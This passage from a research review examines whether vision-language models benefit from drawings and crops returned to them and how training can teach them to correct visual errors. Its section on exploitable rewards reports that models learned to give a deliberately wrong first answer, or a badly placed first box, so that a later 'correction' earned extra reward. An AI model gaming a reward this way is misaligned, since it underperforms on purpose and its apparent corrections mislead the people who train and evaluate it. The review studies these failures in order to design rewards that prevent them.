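Both kinds of check depend on a critic that can read pictures. Suppose again that a model counts the chairs in 50 photographs with five chairs and 50 with six, and misses a hidden chair in 25 of the six-chair photographs. It then draws a plan for each photograph that accurately shows the chairs it counted. If the critic misses the same 25 chairs, it counts five in both the photograph and the plan each time, so it reports a match and detects none of the errors.

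A critic that misses different chairs is not necessarily better. Say that it reads the plans perfectly but overlooks the hidden chair in a random half of the six-chair photographs. It will then detect about 12 or 13 of the 25 errors, but it will also wrongly reject about 12 or 13 of the 25 plans that correctly show six chairs. If the model always does what the critic says, accuracy stays at 75%. In the notation used earlier, with r = b = 1,

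(0.25 × 0.5) − (0.75 × 1/6) = 0.

The drawing helps only if it makes the photograph easier to read correctly. For example, an empty place at the far end of the drawn table might show the critic where to look in the photograph. For a consistency check, the critic needs to read only the drawing, which is usually simpler than a photograph. But the critic can still miss a small overlap or a line that stops just short of a corner, and comparing the drawing with the original will not make up for that mistake.

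Some systems use software for part of this work. *RefineSVG* (2026) has an external renderer compare the drawing with the target and return a map of the differences, which the model uses to revise its code. *LiveWorkspace* (2026), a system for rebuilding web pages from screenshots, describes the target page and the current page in the same structured format, which makes mismatches explicit. The shared format makes the comparison easier but does not correct a misreading of the target. *Improved Iterative Refinement for Chart-to-Code Generation via Structured Instruction* (2025) found that an explicit written description of the differences improved the next version of the chart.

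An accurate critique helps only if the model applies it when revising. *ViCo* (2026), another system for copying charts, adds constraints to prevent what it calls the "say one thing, do another" problem, in which the model identifies one fault and then changes something else.

Automatic comparison also works best when the drawing and the target should look alike. A program can subtract one bar chart from another and find a bar that is too short. If it subtracted a plan of a dining table from a photograph taken at an angle, almost everything would differ, including the five chairs the model had counted correctly. The critic would still have to recognise the sixth chair, which the model missed, in the photograph.

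## Whether models use the pictures returned to them

The last step in the argument for drawing is that a model can read the picture it gets back and act on what it finds. The gains of systems such as Canvas-of-Thought and MIRROR fit that claim, but accuracy can rise for reasons unrelated to the returned picture. To request a picture, a model has to identify what matters and write down where to look, and this planning might help even if no picture came back. The extra steps also let it reason for longer. If developers trained the model to use the tool, the training may have made it better at reading images in general.

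Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, measured this last effect. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B by reinforcement learning to use a crop-and-zoom tool. The model writes the coordinates of a region, and software crops the image to that region, enlarges it and returns it. More than 70% of the change in accuracy during training also appeared when the models answered without the tool. Models given the same training but never the tool were about equally accurate at direct inference, with 64.4% against 63.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and 67.8% against 68.1% for Qwen3-VL. Comparing only the original and trained models would therefore overstate how much the crops contributed, since most of the gains came from elsewhere.

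### Usefulness and dependence

Returned pictures are useful if a model does better with correct ones than with none. A model depends on them if it does worse when someone corrupts them. If A stands for accuracy, then

usefulness = A_correct − A_none

dependence = A_correct − A_corrupted

and therefore

dependence = usefulness + (A_none − A_corrupted).

The term in brackets is the harm that misleading pictures do compared with no pictures at all.

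Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without drawings, 60 with correct drawings and 45 with corrupted ones. The correct drawings didn't help, perhaps because they showed only what the model had already read from the original image. But the model still depends on its drawings, because it relied on the corrupted ones and got 15 more questions wrong. A model that is better at checking its drawings might also score 60 without them, but 75 with correct drawings and 60 with corrupted ones, since it would detect the corruption and go back to the original image. Its dependence is also 15 points, but all of it comes from correct drawings improving its score.

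Dependence is therefore evidence that a model reads the pictures it gets. The argument for drawing also needs usefulness.

### Four conditions in See2Think

*See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured both with 1,200 problems from nine existing datasets. Of these, 600 involve flat diagrams and puzzles, including geometry, physics and chemistry, 200 ask about objects in computer-generated 3D scenes, and 400 concern everyday situations, robots and physical events.

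To remove problems that don't require the image, the researchers gave one model the image and the question and had it write a detailed caption without answering. A second model then tried five times to answer from the question and caption alone. If it succeeded at least three times, the researchers dropped the problem. This filter makes it likely that the original image matters, but it does not test whether a drawing would help.

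Each of four models attempted every problem under four conditions, always with the original image available:

- **Text reasoning.** The model writes a chain of thought.
- **Planned but undrawn actions.** The model proposes visual actions, such as highlighting an object or adding a line to a figure, but no software carries them out. The prompt warns the model not to treat them as evidence.
- **Drawn actions.** A separate renderer carries out each action on the image and returns the result.
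- **Corrupted drawings.** An image editor changes details that matter to the answer while keeping the picture natural-looking. The model gets no warning.

The table gives the percentage of problems answered correctly.

| Model | Text reasoning | Planned, undrawn | Drawn | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| o3 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
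| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 | 34.8 |

Drawing the planned actions helped only o3, which then solved just three more of the 1,200 problems than it did with text reasoning. GPT-5.5 did worst on geometry, where one might expect drawing to help most. It scored 81% with text reasoning, 60% with undrawn plans and 46% with drawings. By contrast, Canvas-of-Thought almost doubled the earlier GPT-5's score on a test that includes geometry. The drawing tool may explain part of the difference, since the canvas runs exact code that the model can edit.

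Corrupted drawings lowered every model's accuracy, by about one point for Qwen and more than four for o3. A two-point drop in one model could be chance, but accuracy fell in all four.

The experiment is a cleaner test of whether the model depends on the pictures than of whether they help it. The drawn and corrupted conditions used the same prompt, which required a visual action in the first step. The prompt for undrawn plans asked for one only where it would help. Some of the loss from drawing may therefore come from actions that the model would otherwise have skipped.

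### Where false drawings did the most harm

Averaging the four models within each kind of problem gives a clearer picture than the overall scores.

| Kind of problem | Text reasoning | Planned, undrawn | Drawn | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagrams and puzzles | 47.5 | 44.5 | 43.0 | 42.9 |
| 3D scenes | 63.4 | 64.9 | 63.6 | 50.0 |
| Everyday scenes and events | 39.1 | 38.9 | 38.8 | 38.4 |

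In the 3D scenes, corrupting the drawings lowered scores by 13.6 points, although correct drawings scored 1.3 points lower than undrawn plans. The drawings clearly affected the models' answers, but the correct ones didn't help. In one example, false markers changed o3's count of objects from two to five. The unaltered scene was still in its context, so comparing the two pictures would have exposed the change. These models evidently relied on the returned picture more than they checked it, which is a serious weakness in a critic.

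Accuracy also doesn't capture many changes in answers, including those from one wrong answer to another. The share of problems where a model's answer differed between the drawn and corrupted conditions ranged from 32.7% for Gemini to 54.2% for Qwen. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

The corruption did not always work as intended. Of 120 corrupted drawings that Yan and colleagues checked by hand, 68 met all their criteria, such as changing something relevant and looking plausible. On those 68 problems, the number of right answers fell from 29 to 23. This drop is larger than in the full experiment, which suggests that the overall figures understate how much models depend on the drawings, though the sample is small.

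### Relevant actions, unfaithful drawings

To find out where the drawings went wrong, Yan and colleagues had GPT-5.4 select the most important visual step in each attempt and score it 0, 0.5 or 1 on relevance, faithfulness and uptake. Relevance is whether the step targets something that matters to the problem, faithfulness is whether the renderer did what the model asked, and uptake is whether the later reasoning uses what the drawing shows.

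| Model | Relevance | Faithfulness | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.985 | 0.616 | 0.772 |
| o3 | 0.978 | 0.614 | 0.830 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.976 | 0.630 | 0.694 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.958 | 0.594 | 0.871 |

The models nearly always chose a relevant action, but the renderer often carried it out badly. Qwen used its drawings the most and had the lowest accuracy, while Gemini used them the least and had the highest. The uptake scores seem to reflect actual use of the pictures, at least in the 3D scenes, where corruption lowered accuracy by 15.5 points in attempts with full uptake and by 3.5 points in attempts with none.

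These scores are approximate. Two people reviewed 240 of the attempts and found at least 92% of the judgements partly or fully reasonable. But one reviewer called 84% of the faithfulness scores fully reasonable and the other only 57%.

Drawing may have helped so little because the renderer was unfaithful. If so, the faithful drawings should have helped. The published percentages let us count how many answers changed between the planned and drawn conditions for all four models combined.

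| Faithfulness of the drawing | Attempts | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 285 | 23 | 41 | −18 |
| 0.5 | 3,140 | 304 | 334 | −30 |
| 1 | 1,375 | 121 | 121 | 0 |

Bad drawings hurt accuracy. Fully faithful drawings brought no net improvement, since they accompanied exactly as many corrections as new errors. Random variation between two runs would also produce equal numbers of each.

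A drawing can match what the model asked for and still be wrong. If a model asks the renderer to highlight the wrong bus and the renderer does so, the drawing counts as fully faithful but repeats the model's mistake, like the plan of a table with five chairs. Some of the attempts with faithful drawings must have contained such errors, so the zero in the table does not show that correct drawings are useless. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark called MIRA, in which supplying correct visual cues raised performance by 33.7% but models could not produce such cues themselves.

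### Cropping photographs on V*

A crop avoids most of these difficulties, because its content comes from the photograph instead of the model's hypothesis. It can also add detail by spreading a small object over more image tokens.

Most research on crops uses V*, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs. The questions include what a glove is made of and whether a telephone is to the left or right of a lamp.

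Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, used V* and four other tests to find out whether crops cause the answers that follow them. Their causal graph has three paths from the image and question to the answer. In the first, the image and question influence the answer directly. In the second, they lead the model to request a crop, and the crop's content influences the answer. In the third, the request itself influences the answer, independently of the crop's content. For instance, a model that writes "I will zoom in on the blue rubber glove" may become more confident in "rubber" whatever the crop shows.

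Comparing accuracy with and without tools mixes all these effects. Wang and colleagues therefore intervened at three levels. They switched the tool on or off, replaced every crop in an attempt with one from a random place in the same photograph, and replaced a single crop while keeping all the earlier text fixed.

The table shows V* accuracy for the first two interventions. In the last column, a model that reached the 12-call limit had to answer immediately instead of failing for not answering. DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and Thyme never reached the limit.

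| Model | Direct inference | Real crops | Random crops | Random crops, forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | – |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | – |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | – |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 69.6 |

The crops did not help DeepEyes. It made one crop request per question on average, but its accuracy was the same without the crops. When the crops showed the wrong part of the image, its accuracy was half a percentage point higher, a difference of one question.

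Thyme scored three points higher with its tool than without it, but most of that gain must come from something other than the pictures the tool returned, such as the different instructions Thyme received in each condition. It called the tool only about once every ten questions, and two of the three points remained when the crops were random.

Mini-o3 lost 64.2 points with random crops. Real crops had added only 5.5 points to direct inference, so misleading crops caused the other 58.7 points of the loss. Much of this harm came from how the model reacted. In the glove example, when the returned crop did not match its request, the model concluded that it had missed the target and tried new coordinates. Retrying is sensible after one bad crop, but every later crop was random too, so the average number of calls rose from 2.1 to 9.1, and 84.8% of attempts reached the limit.

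Forcing an answer recovered 13 of the 64.2 points Mini-o3 had lost and well over half of the loss for the two Qwen models. All three still did worse than with direct inference, even though they had the whole photograph. They could detect that a returned picture was wrong but did not reliably go back to the original. Qwen3-VL-8B sometimes did so when the picture was obviously faulty. It scored 61.8% with plain black images in place of crops, about twice its score with random crops, and in one case it attributed the black image to a technical problem and answered from the original photograph.

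### What one returned picture contributes

Replacing every crop changes the rest of the attempt, so it cannot show what any single crop was worth. For that, Wang and colleagues stopped the model at a given point and read off the probabilities it assigned to the answer options. They define the gap g as

g = P(right option) − P(most probable wrong option)

which runs from −1 to 1. They measured it before a call, after the real crop, and after a crop of the same shape from elsewhere in the photograph. The contribution of the crop's content, which they call Visual Evidence Gain, is

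VEG = (g_real − g_before) − (g_random − g_before) = g_real − g_random.

Suppose the gap is 0.2 before the call, 0.7 after the real crop and 0.5 after the random one. The gap grew by 0.5 with the real crop and by 0.3 with the random one, so the content of the real crop accounts for only 0.2 of the growth.

| Model | Average change, real crop | Average change, random crop | Average VEG | Calls with almost no VEG |
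|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 81% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 56% |

DeepEyes became much more confident in the right answer after a crop, but nearly nine tenths of the increase also occurred with a random crop. Its training may have accustomed it to answering only after a crop, which would make its preferences less definite beforehand. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the content of the crop accounted for the whole increase. Many of this model's calls were useless because in 64% of cases the gap already exceeded 0.95 before the call, so a crop could add almost nothing. In the remaining cases the average VEG was 0.55, which is strong evidence that the model reads crops and benefits from them when it is unsure.

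VEG measures only the immediate effect on the answer. A crop that shows the model where to look next might be useful and still score zero. VEG also requires access to a model's probabilities, so it works only with open models.

Wang and colleagues also argue that the benefits of cropping come mostly from a minority of "calibrated" attempts. In these, the model was not almost certain at the start, at least one crop had a VEG of 0.01 or more, and the model stopped calling the tool in time. On V*, 45% of Mini-o3's attempts were calibrated, compared with 21% of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 8% of DeepEyes's. These attempts account for 3.3 of the 5.5 points that Mini-o3 gained from its tool and all of Qwen3-VL-8B's gain.

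This is less surprising than it sounds, because an attempt has positive VEG only if a crop moved the model towards the right answer. The small number of such attempts is more informative.

### Noticing a missed target

A model that checks its answer against a crop has to recognise whether the crop shows what the question asks about. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on V* by replacing a model's first crop with either one centred on the target or a random one that misses it, then checking what the model writes next.

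| Model | Claims to see a target that is absent | Denies seeing a target that is present |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTWI | 2.2% | 8.7% |

DeepEyes reported the target as present in almost every crop, including 98% of completely black images. Its reports had little to do with what the crops contained, which explains why random crops did not affect its accuracy. CodeV had the opposite bias even though its developers had rewarded it for cropping the right region, so finding the right region and reading what is there are evidently separate skills.

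When Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training, the problem grew. The model's accuracy on V* without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while its rate of false claims rose from 51.7% to 100%. They suggest that the training questions were too easy. A model that can answer without zooming earns its reward whether or not it reads the crop. But a model can learn to benefit from returned pictures. They trained their own model, FaithTWI, on questions where the right crop makes a difference. It scored 77.3% with its tool and 71.5% without it on HR-Bench 8K, a benchmark of very detailed photographs.

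In an earlier experiment, reported in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) either moved the crops of DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner to the wrong place or had GPT-4o insert mistakes into the models' written reasoning. Misplaced crops hardly changed accuracy, but mistakes in the text changed it a great deal. Inserting mistakes is the stronger intervention, because a sentence can assert something false about the very point in question, while a misplaced crop usually just lacks the evidence. Even so, the result is consistent with the harm that Fan and colleagues traced to outdated descriptions in a model's own text.

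### Training without the returned picture

A model trained with crops may fail without them simply because the situation is unfamiliar. Shao and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the returned pictures from one version's training as well. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 65,000 worked examples of tool use. One version received the returned images. The other, called TextCall, still wrote out its reasons and the code for each crop, but received a fixed line of text in place of every returned image. TextCall kept the original image throughout, so this report counts it as reasoning in text with the image in view.

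| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | V* | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with returned images | 78.53 | 69.84 |
| Trained with the placeholder (TextCall) | 78.01 | 71.23 |
| Untrained, told to use tools | 62.83 | 60.85 |
| Untrained, answering directly | 80.63 | 73.93 |

The two trained versions' scores on V* differ by one question out of 191. Shao and colleagues conclude that visual tools help mainly because the model writes down where to look and what to look for when it requests a picture.

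The last row of the table suggests a less interesting explanation, since the untrained model did better than both trained versions when it answered the question directly. Training improved the model's poor performance in an unfamiliar tool-using format, but on V* it produced no gain over direct inference, so neither the pictures nor the text can be credited with one. The comparison shows that the returned images were unnecessary for this level of performance, but not that they would be unnecessary for a model that gains from cropping, such as Qwen3-VL-8B.

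Further experiments by Shao and colleagues also suggest that the text matters less than they conclude. In a smaller run with 9,500 examples, TextCall scored 76.96% on V*, while a version trained on the same examples without the reasoning or the crop code scored 79.06%. Shao and colleagues attribute that second score to the original model's ability to answer directly. The stripped version did score almost eight points lower than TextCall on a test of spatial relations and counting. Another model, trained on crop coordinates shuffled between examples, averaged 78.6%, compared with 78.3% for one trained on correct coordinates. Any benefit from the text therefore does not seem to depend on learning from accurate locations.

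They also tested Gemini 3 Flash on 1,000 questions from the training data. It answered 51.2% correctly from the question alone, 73.5% with the original image, 73.1% with only the text written before the first crop, and 79.4% with both the image and the text. The text may have helped so much because the model that wrote it could see the image. The comparison used the original image, not the returned crops, so it does not measure what the crops added.

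Shao and colleagues limit their claim to current training data and tests, and they used one main model and mostly single training runs. They expect returned pictures to matter more where words cannot capture a visual difference, such as a slight change in a curve. *Visual Thoughts* (2025) reports evidence of this kind. Reasoning that included intermediate images gave better results throughout than reasoning in which text descriptions replaced them, and the advantage was largest on hard problems. However, the comparison favours images for the same reason that revision without the image is weak.

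### From reading a picture to repairing an error

Most of these experiments test pictures that a model requests while it is still working out its first answer. None of the main comparisons tests whether a model can repair its own wrong answer when given that answer and a picture. The analysis by Ma and colleagues comes closest, because it follows the questions that a model gets wrong without a tool. They count the wrong answers that the tool turns right and the right answers that it turns wrong, as one would for a round of revision, but the model never sees its earlier answer. During training, the tool turned fewer right answers wrong. The number of wrong answers it fixed stopped growing early for Qwen2.5-VL and fell for Qwen3-VL. This was partly because the models needed less help as they improved, and the questions they still got wrong were harder. But on questions that a model had failed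 from the start and still could not answer without the tool, it hardly got better at answering after a crop.

The corrections that did occur were mostly genuine. Two doctoral students and Gemini 3 Pro reviewed 187 questions that Qwen3-VL got right only after a tool call, and agreed that the crops were a sensible way to find the answer in 174 of them. For Qwen2.5-VL, which had not used the tool before this training, the figure was 52 of 82.

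Ma and colleagues also examined 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered wrongly both before and after training, and still got wrong with the tool available. In 271 of them, the model never requested a crop. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 of these and judged that it should have requested one in 82. The model did request a crop in the other 99 cases, and the crop showed the wrong place in 52 and the right place in 47. In 10 of those 47, the target was still hard to make out after zooming. In the remaining 37, the crop contained enough for a person to answer the question, but the model still answered wrongly.

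## Training models to correct visual errors

A model that answers wrongly even with a clear crop in its context may lack a skill that training can supply, and the same may be true of a model that fails to correct itself using text alone. Most of the models that failed to correct themselves when prompted had little training in doing so, so their failures don't show that text is unsuited to correcting visual errors. Training is a better test, because if a model learns to correct misreadings without a new image, the earlier failures came at least partly from a missing skill.

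### Sherlock

In *Sherlock*, Ding and Zhang (2025) first measured how often reasoning models recover from a mistake. They tested LLaVA-CoT, trained on worked examples, and VL-Rethinker, trained by reinforcement learning. A language model introduced an error into one influential step in the first half of each solution, and the original model continued from there. On 1,000 MathVista questions, LLaVA-CoT wrote a word such as "wait", "however" or "check" after the error in 10.4% of cases, and VL-Rethinker in 9.4%. Those continuations reached the right answer 27.9% and 63.8% of the time, respectively.

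Models can also recover without writing such a word, but they can't have done so often here, because overall accuracy fell to about 25%, roughly chance. However, these errors were planted, and models may handle their own errors differently.

VL-Rethinker's low figure is striking because its developers had trained it to reflect. *Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* describes their method, forced rethinking, as encouraging reflection through longer, text-only chains of thought.

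Ding and Zhang's training method, also called Sherlock, teaches a model to revise its responses in text alone, with the image in view. The model first learns from 10,000 worked examples and practises turning a weaker model's response to each one into the good response. Preference training on another 10,000 worked examples then makes good responses more probable and bad ones less probable. To get a bad response, Ding and Zhang cut a good solution at a random step, add noise to the image and let the model finish. The model then learns to replace only the bad ending. Because of the image noise, many of these endings probably contain visual misreadings.

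In the last stage, the model trains on questions without answers. It revises each response three times, and if all three revisions agree, the third becomes the preferred response. The table gives average scores on eight tests for models built on the same 11-billion-parameter version of Llama.

| Model | First answer | After three revisions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | 63.2 | 63.0 |
| Mulberry | 63.9 | 63.8 |
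| Sherlock, worked examples only | 62.2 | 63.0 |
| Sherlock, with preference training | 63.2 | 64.4 |
| Sherlock, after training without answers | 64.1 | 65.4 |

Training turned a small loss from revision into a small gain. If we treat the scores as percentages of right answers, the final gain of 1.3 points equals correcting about 1 in 28 wrong answers without spoiling any right ones. A majority vote over eight separate answers reached 65.1 and took twice as long. The vote did better than revision on MMBench, a general test, and worse on HallusionBench, where revision raised the score from 48.7 to 51.2.

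The gain on HallusionBench suggests that the model sometimes used the image better on a second pass, though not every correction needed the image. In one example, the question is whether the centre of the left half of a picture is smaller than the centre of the right half. Sherlock's first response describes the two circles as identical in size but then answers "yes", a contradiction that a critic could have corrected without seeing the picture.

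Learning to revise also seems to improve first answers. When Ding and Zhang used all 20,000 examples for fine-tuning alone, first answers averaged 62.0 after ordinary fine-tuning and 62.8 after fine-tuning that included revision.

### Learning from corrections without revising

*Self-Correction is More than Refinement* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2024) aims solely to improve a model's first answers. It points out that revising an answer leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model may repeat the mistake the next time it gets the question.

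Self-Correction Learning, a method by He and colleagues, starts with ordinary text-only revision. A model answers a multiple-choice question about an image, and a prompt then asks whether it missed any details. One model counted two blue chairs in a photograph and, after this prompt, noticed a third, white one. Another time, the same model changed a correct "cylinder" to a wrong "sphere". The method keeps both kinds of case and uses preference training to make the model favour the right answer over the wrong one.

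They found that untrained models struggled to correct themselves, but training on these pairs of right and wrong answers improved the models' first answers. This may be because a revision that makes a right answer wrong lowers accuracy at test time but is as useful for training as one that fixes a wrong answer, since both produce a right and a wrong answer to the same question from the same model.

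Sorting these answers requires knowing which one is right, so the method relies on the datasets' answer keys, although He and colleagues describe it as needing no external feedback. Most of their test questions also came from the same datasets as the training questions, so the improvement might not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of images.

### Pairing wrong and right attempts

Reinforcement learning can reward successful corrections only if the model makes some. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* shows that these are rare. Adding "Wait" after the answers of Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking changed 0.3% of them from wrong to right and 0.2% from right to wrong, which raised accuracy from 79.8% to 79.9%. Adding "Alternatively" instead lowered accuracy to 79.5%.

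The paper's method, Octopus, makes more examples by recombining attempts. The model writes two complete attempts in each response, with a marker between them. Suppose it writes eight responses to a question. In five of them both attempts are right, and in three both are wrong, so the model has corrected nothing. But each of the three wrong first attempts can be paired with any of the five right second attempts, which gives

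3 × 5 = 15

examples of a wrong answer followed by a right one. Octopus draws on all 64 possible pairs and trains on 16 examples per question, balanced as far as possible between those that end right and those that end wrong.

Before this stage, the model needs to learn the two-attempt format. A larger model with access to the correct answers wrote the second attempts used to teach it. Similarly, a teacher with the answers supplied many of MIRROR's training examples.

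| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|
| None | 62.2 |
| Two-attempt format only | 63.4 |
| Standard reinforcement learning, 16 responses per question | 70.7 |
| Octopus without recombined attempts | 67.4 |
| Octopus with randomly recombined attempts | 68.6 |
| Octopus | 71.7 |

Choosing the pairs carefully therefore mattered, but the advantage over standard reinforcement learning was only one point. Each training step took Octopus about 72% as long, because it generated half as many responses. On MMStar, a general visual test, a plot shows that the trained model's second attempts were more accurate than its first. The paper gives no table of before-and-after accuracy for this model, so the size of the effect across the seven tests is unclear.

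Two of its examples show different kinds of correction. In one, the model had to count the years in which a line on a chart was above 4%. It read 4.1% for 2010 but wrote that this was not over 4. It then recounted but listed only the five years it had already accepted. The second attempt included 2010 and reached the right answer, six. The text already contained the 4.1% figure the model needed to correct this error.

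In the other example, the model was asked for the lowest yard line visible on a sports field. It first wrote that it could see the 1-yard line. In its second attempt, it wrote that no such line was visible and correctly answered 30. The model seems to have corrected a misreading without getting a new picture. But the prompt tells it to start its second attempt from scratch, so some of these corrections may be more like sampling again than finding a fault in the first attempt.

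### Rewards that a model can exploit

A reward for correction can teach a model to make mistakes. One scheme tested in the Octopus paper gave these rewards:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | 1.0 |
| right | right | 0.75 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 |
| right | wrong | −0.25 |

A model that can solve a problem earns 0.25 more reward if it first gives a wrong answer. After about 200 training steps, the model began to do this. In one problem, the ratio of AB to AC is 2:5 and AC is 25. The model correctly worked out that AB is 10, which is option B, but gave option D as its first answer and then changed it to B. A count of changes from wrong to right would include this as a successful correction.

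Octopus avoids this by treating the first attempt as fixed text during the first stage of training. The reward affects only the second attempt, so the model isn't rewarded for making the first one worse. In the second stage, training also affects the first attempt, but only when both attempts are right or both are wrong. Without the first stage, the average score fell from 71.7 to 69.8.

Tripathy and Krishnan ran into the same problem while training a model to draw boxes around objects. Their first training examples began with correct boxes that they had deliberately shifted, and the model learned to start with a bad box. They fixed this by using the model's own mistakes as starting points.

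*Think, Look, and Revise* (2026) uses a reward that may be open to a milder form of exploitation. A response that contains a marker for re-examining the evidence earns 1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. A response without the marker earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, then the expected reward for writing the marker is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is positive whenever p is above one half. A model that is right 80% of the time therefore gains 0.6 per question on average by always writing the marker, even if it never re-examines anything. Separate rewards for accuracy and for locating objects may limit the damage.

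Training can also reward the changes themselves. *SC-Captioner* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to revise image descriptions while they could still see the image. Software lists the objects, attributes and relations that the revision added or removed and compares them with a reference description. The model gains reward for adding a chair that the reference mentions or removing one that it doesn't, and loses reward for most mistaken changes. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, SC-Captioner's best score for describing the right objects was 70.3, compared with 68.9 for preference training and 68.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. The method needs detailed reference descriptions, because it penalises the model for adding a real object that the reference leaves out.

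### Seeing a proposed answer on the image

VRRL, the method proposed in *Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, gives the model a picture of its own answer. In one task, the model must give the coordinates of an item in a table or chart, such as the column header "F1". Software puts a red dot at the proposed point and returns a crop of the area around it. The model then proposes another point or stops. The crop isn't marked right or wrong, but the model may detect that the dot is on the wrong word.

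Training starts with worked examples, some of which contain a wrong first point and later corrections. Reinforcement learning follows, with two additions.

The first addition is to train only on later turns. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a successful attempt makes every turn in it more probable, including a wrong first guess. VRRL picks a turn k at random from the T turns of an attempt and ignores everything before it. The training update is

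Σ_{t=k}^{T} A_t × ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

where a_t is what the model did at turn t, s_t is everything in its context at that point, π is the probability it gave to that action, and A_t measures how much better the attempt did than others at the same question. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the weights that would make the action more probable. Turn t counts only if k is no later than t, which has probability t/T. In a three-turn attempt, the first turn therefore counts a third of the time, the second two thirds, and the last always.

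The other addition is to restart from stored failures. When an attempt ends with a wrong answer, the system removes the decision to stop and saves the rest. Later it loads the saved attempt, lets the model continue in several ways and trains on the continuations. Without these restarts, the model would get less practice at recovering from mistakes as it improved, because it would make fewer of them. VRRL also gives partial credit for a wrong final answer if the model moved closer to the target.

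The training images were small tables in which the model had to locate row or column headers. The out-of-distribution tests used larger tables, cells inside tables, bar charts and scatter plots. The table shows the percentage of items that versions of Qwen2.5-VL located correctly.

| Method | 3B, familiar tables | 3B, out-of-distribution average | 7B, out-of-distribution average |
|---|---|---|---|
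| Untrained, one attempt | 5.3 | 6.0 | 8.8 |
| Untrained, with revision | 5.6 | 4.5 | 8.8 |
| Single-turn reinforcement learning | 96.2 | 30.1 | 70.2 |
| Standard multi-turn training | 99.6 | 40.0 | 73.2 |
| VRRL | 99.6 | 45.7 | 78.4 |

Showing the untrained models their earlier points did not help. On most tests, the 3-billion-parameter model usually repeated its earlier point when it should have revised it. On the familiar tables, it did so in 77.3% of its attempts.

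The 3-billion-parameter model did 15.6 points better with VRRL than with single-turn reinforcement learning. Much of this gain may come from better first attempts. When the researchers added only the stored failures to standard multi-turn training, the model stopped revising and answered each question with a single point. It still averaged 42.6%, 12.5 points above single-turn training. Practice at recovering from mistakes had improved the model's first attempts, as in Sherlock and Self-Correction Learning. With the full version of VRRL, the model did improve over successive turns, so revision also contributed.

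### Revising a path through a maze

The second VRRL task gives clearer evidence of correction. The model sees a grid with holes and obstacles and must write the shortest safe path to a goal as a list of moves. Software draws the path on the map as a red line, and the model then revises the path or stops. Training used maps with three to five squares on a side, and the out-of-distribution maps had six or seven. The table gives the percentage of correct paths.

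| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, familiar sizes | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, larger maps | Qwen3-VL-4B, familiar sizes | Qwen3-VL-4B, larger maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one attempt | 2.4 | 1.4 | 8.4 | 2.2 |
| Untrained, with revision | 2.8 | 1.4 | 34.0 | 5.6 |
| Single-turn reinforcement learning | 85.9 | 29.0 | 93.2 | 34.0 |
| Standard multi-turn training | 85.2 | 26.0 | 87.9 | 36.0 |
| VRRL | 83.9 | 39.2 | 89.1 | 52.2 |

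Without any of this training, the newer Qwen3-VL-4B improved from 8.4% to 34.0% on the smaller maps when it could revise. This suggests that a model can sometimes benefit from revising with visual feedback even without being trained to do so. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the drawing, because the model was also prompted to criticise its path and allowed to try again.

On the larger maps, revision added 13.6 points to the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with VRRL and 23.0 points to that of Qwen3-VL-4B. Their first paths must therefore have been right about

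39.2 − 13.6 = 25.6% and 52.2 − 23.0 = 29.2%

of the time. Both figures are lower than with single-turn reinforcement learning, so in the mazes the whole advantage of VRRL came from revision. Standard multi-turn training had the opposite effect. The models learned to stop after one path, probably because the reward depended only on the final answer and revising earned nothing extra.

### When training did not help

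Tripathy and Krishnan used a similar procedure for boxes around objects in photographs and got a negative result. Their model, Qwen3-VL-4B, proposes a box, receives the photograph with the box drawn on it, and revises the box twice. Before training, these revisions reduced accuracy from 79.6% to 17.0%. Training recovered most of the lost accuracy, but keeping the first box still worked best.

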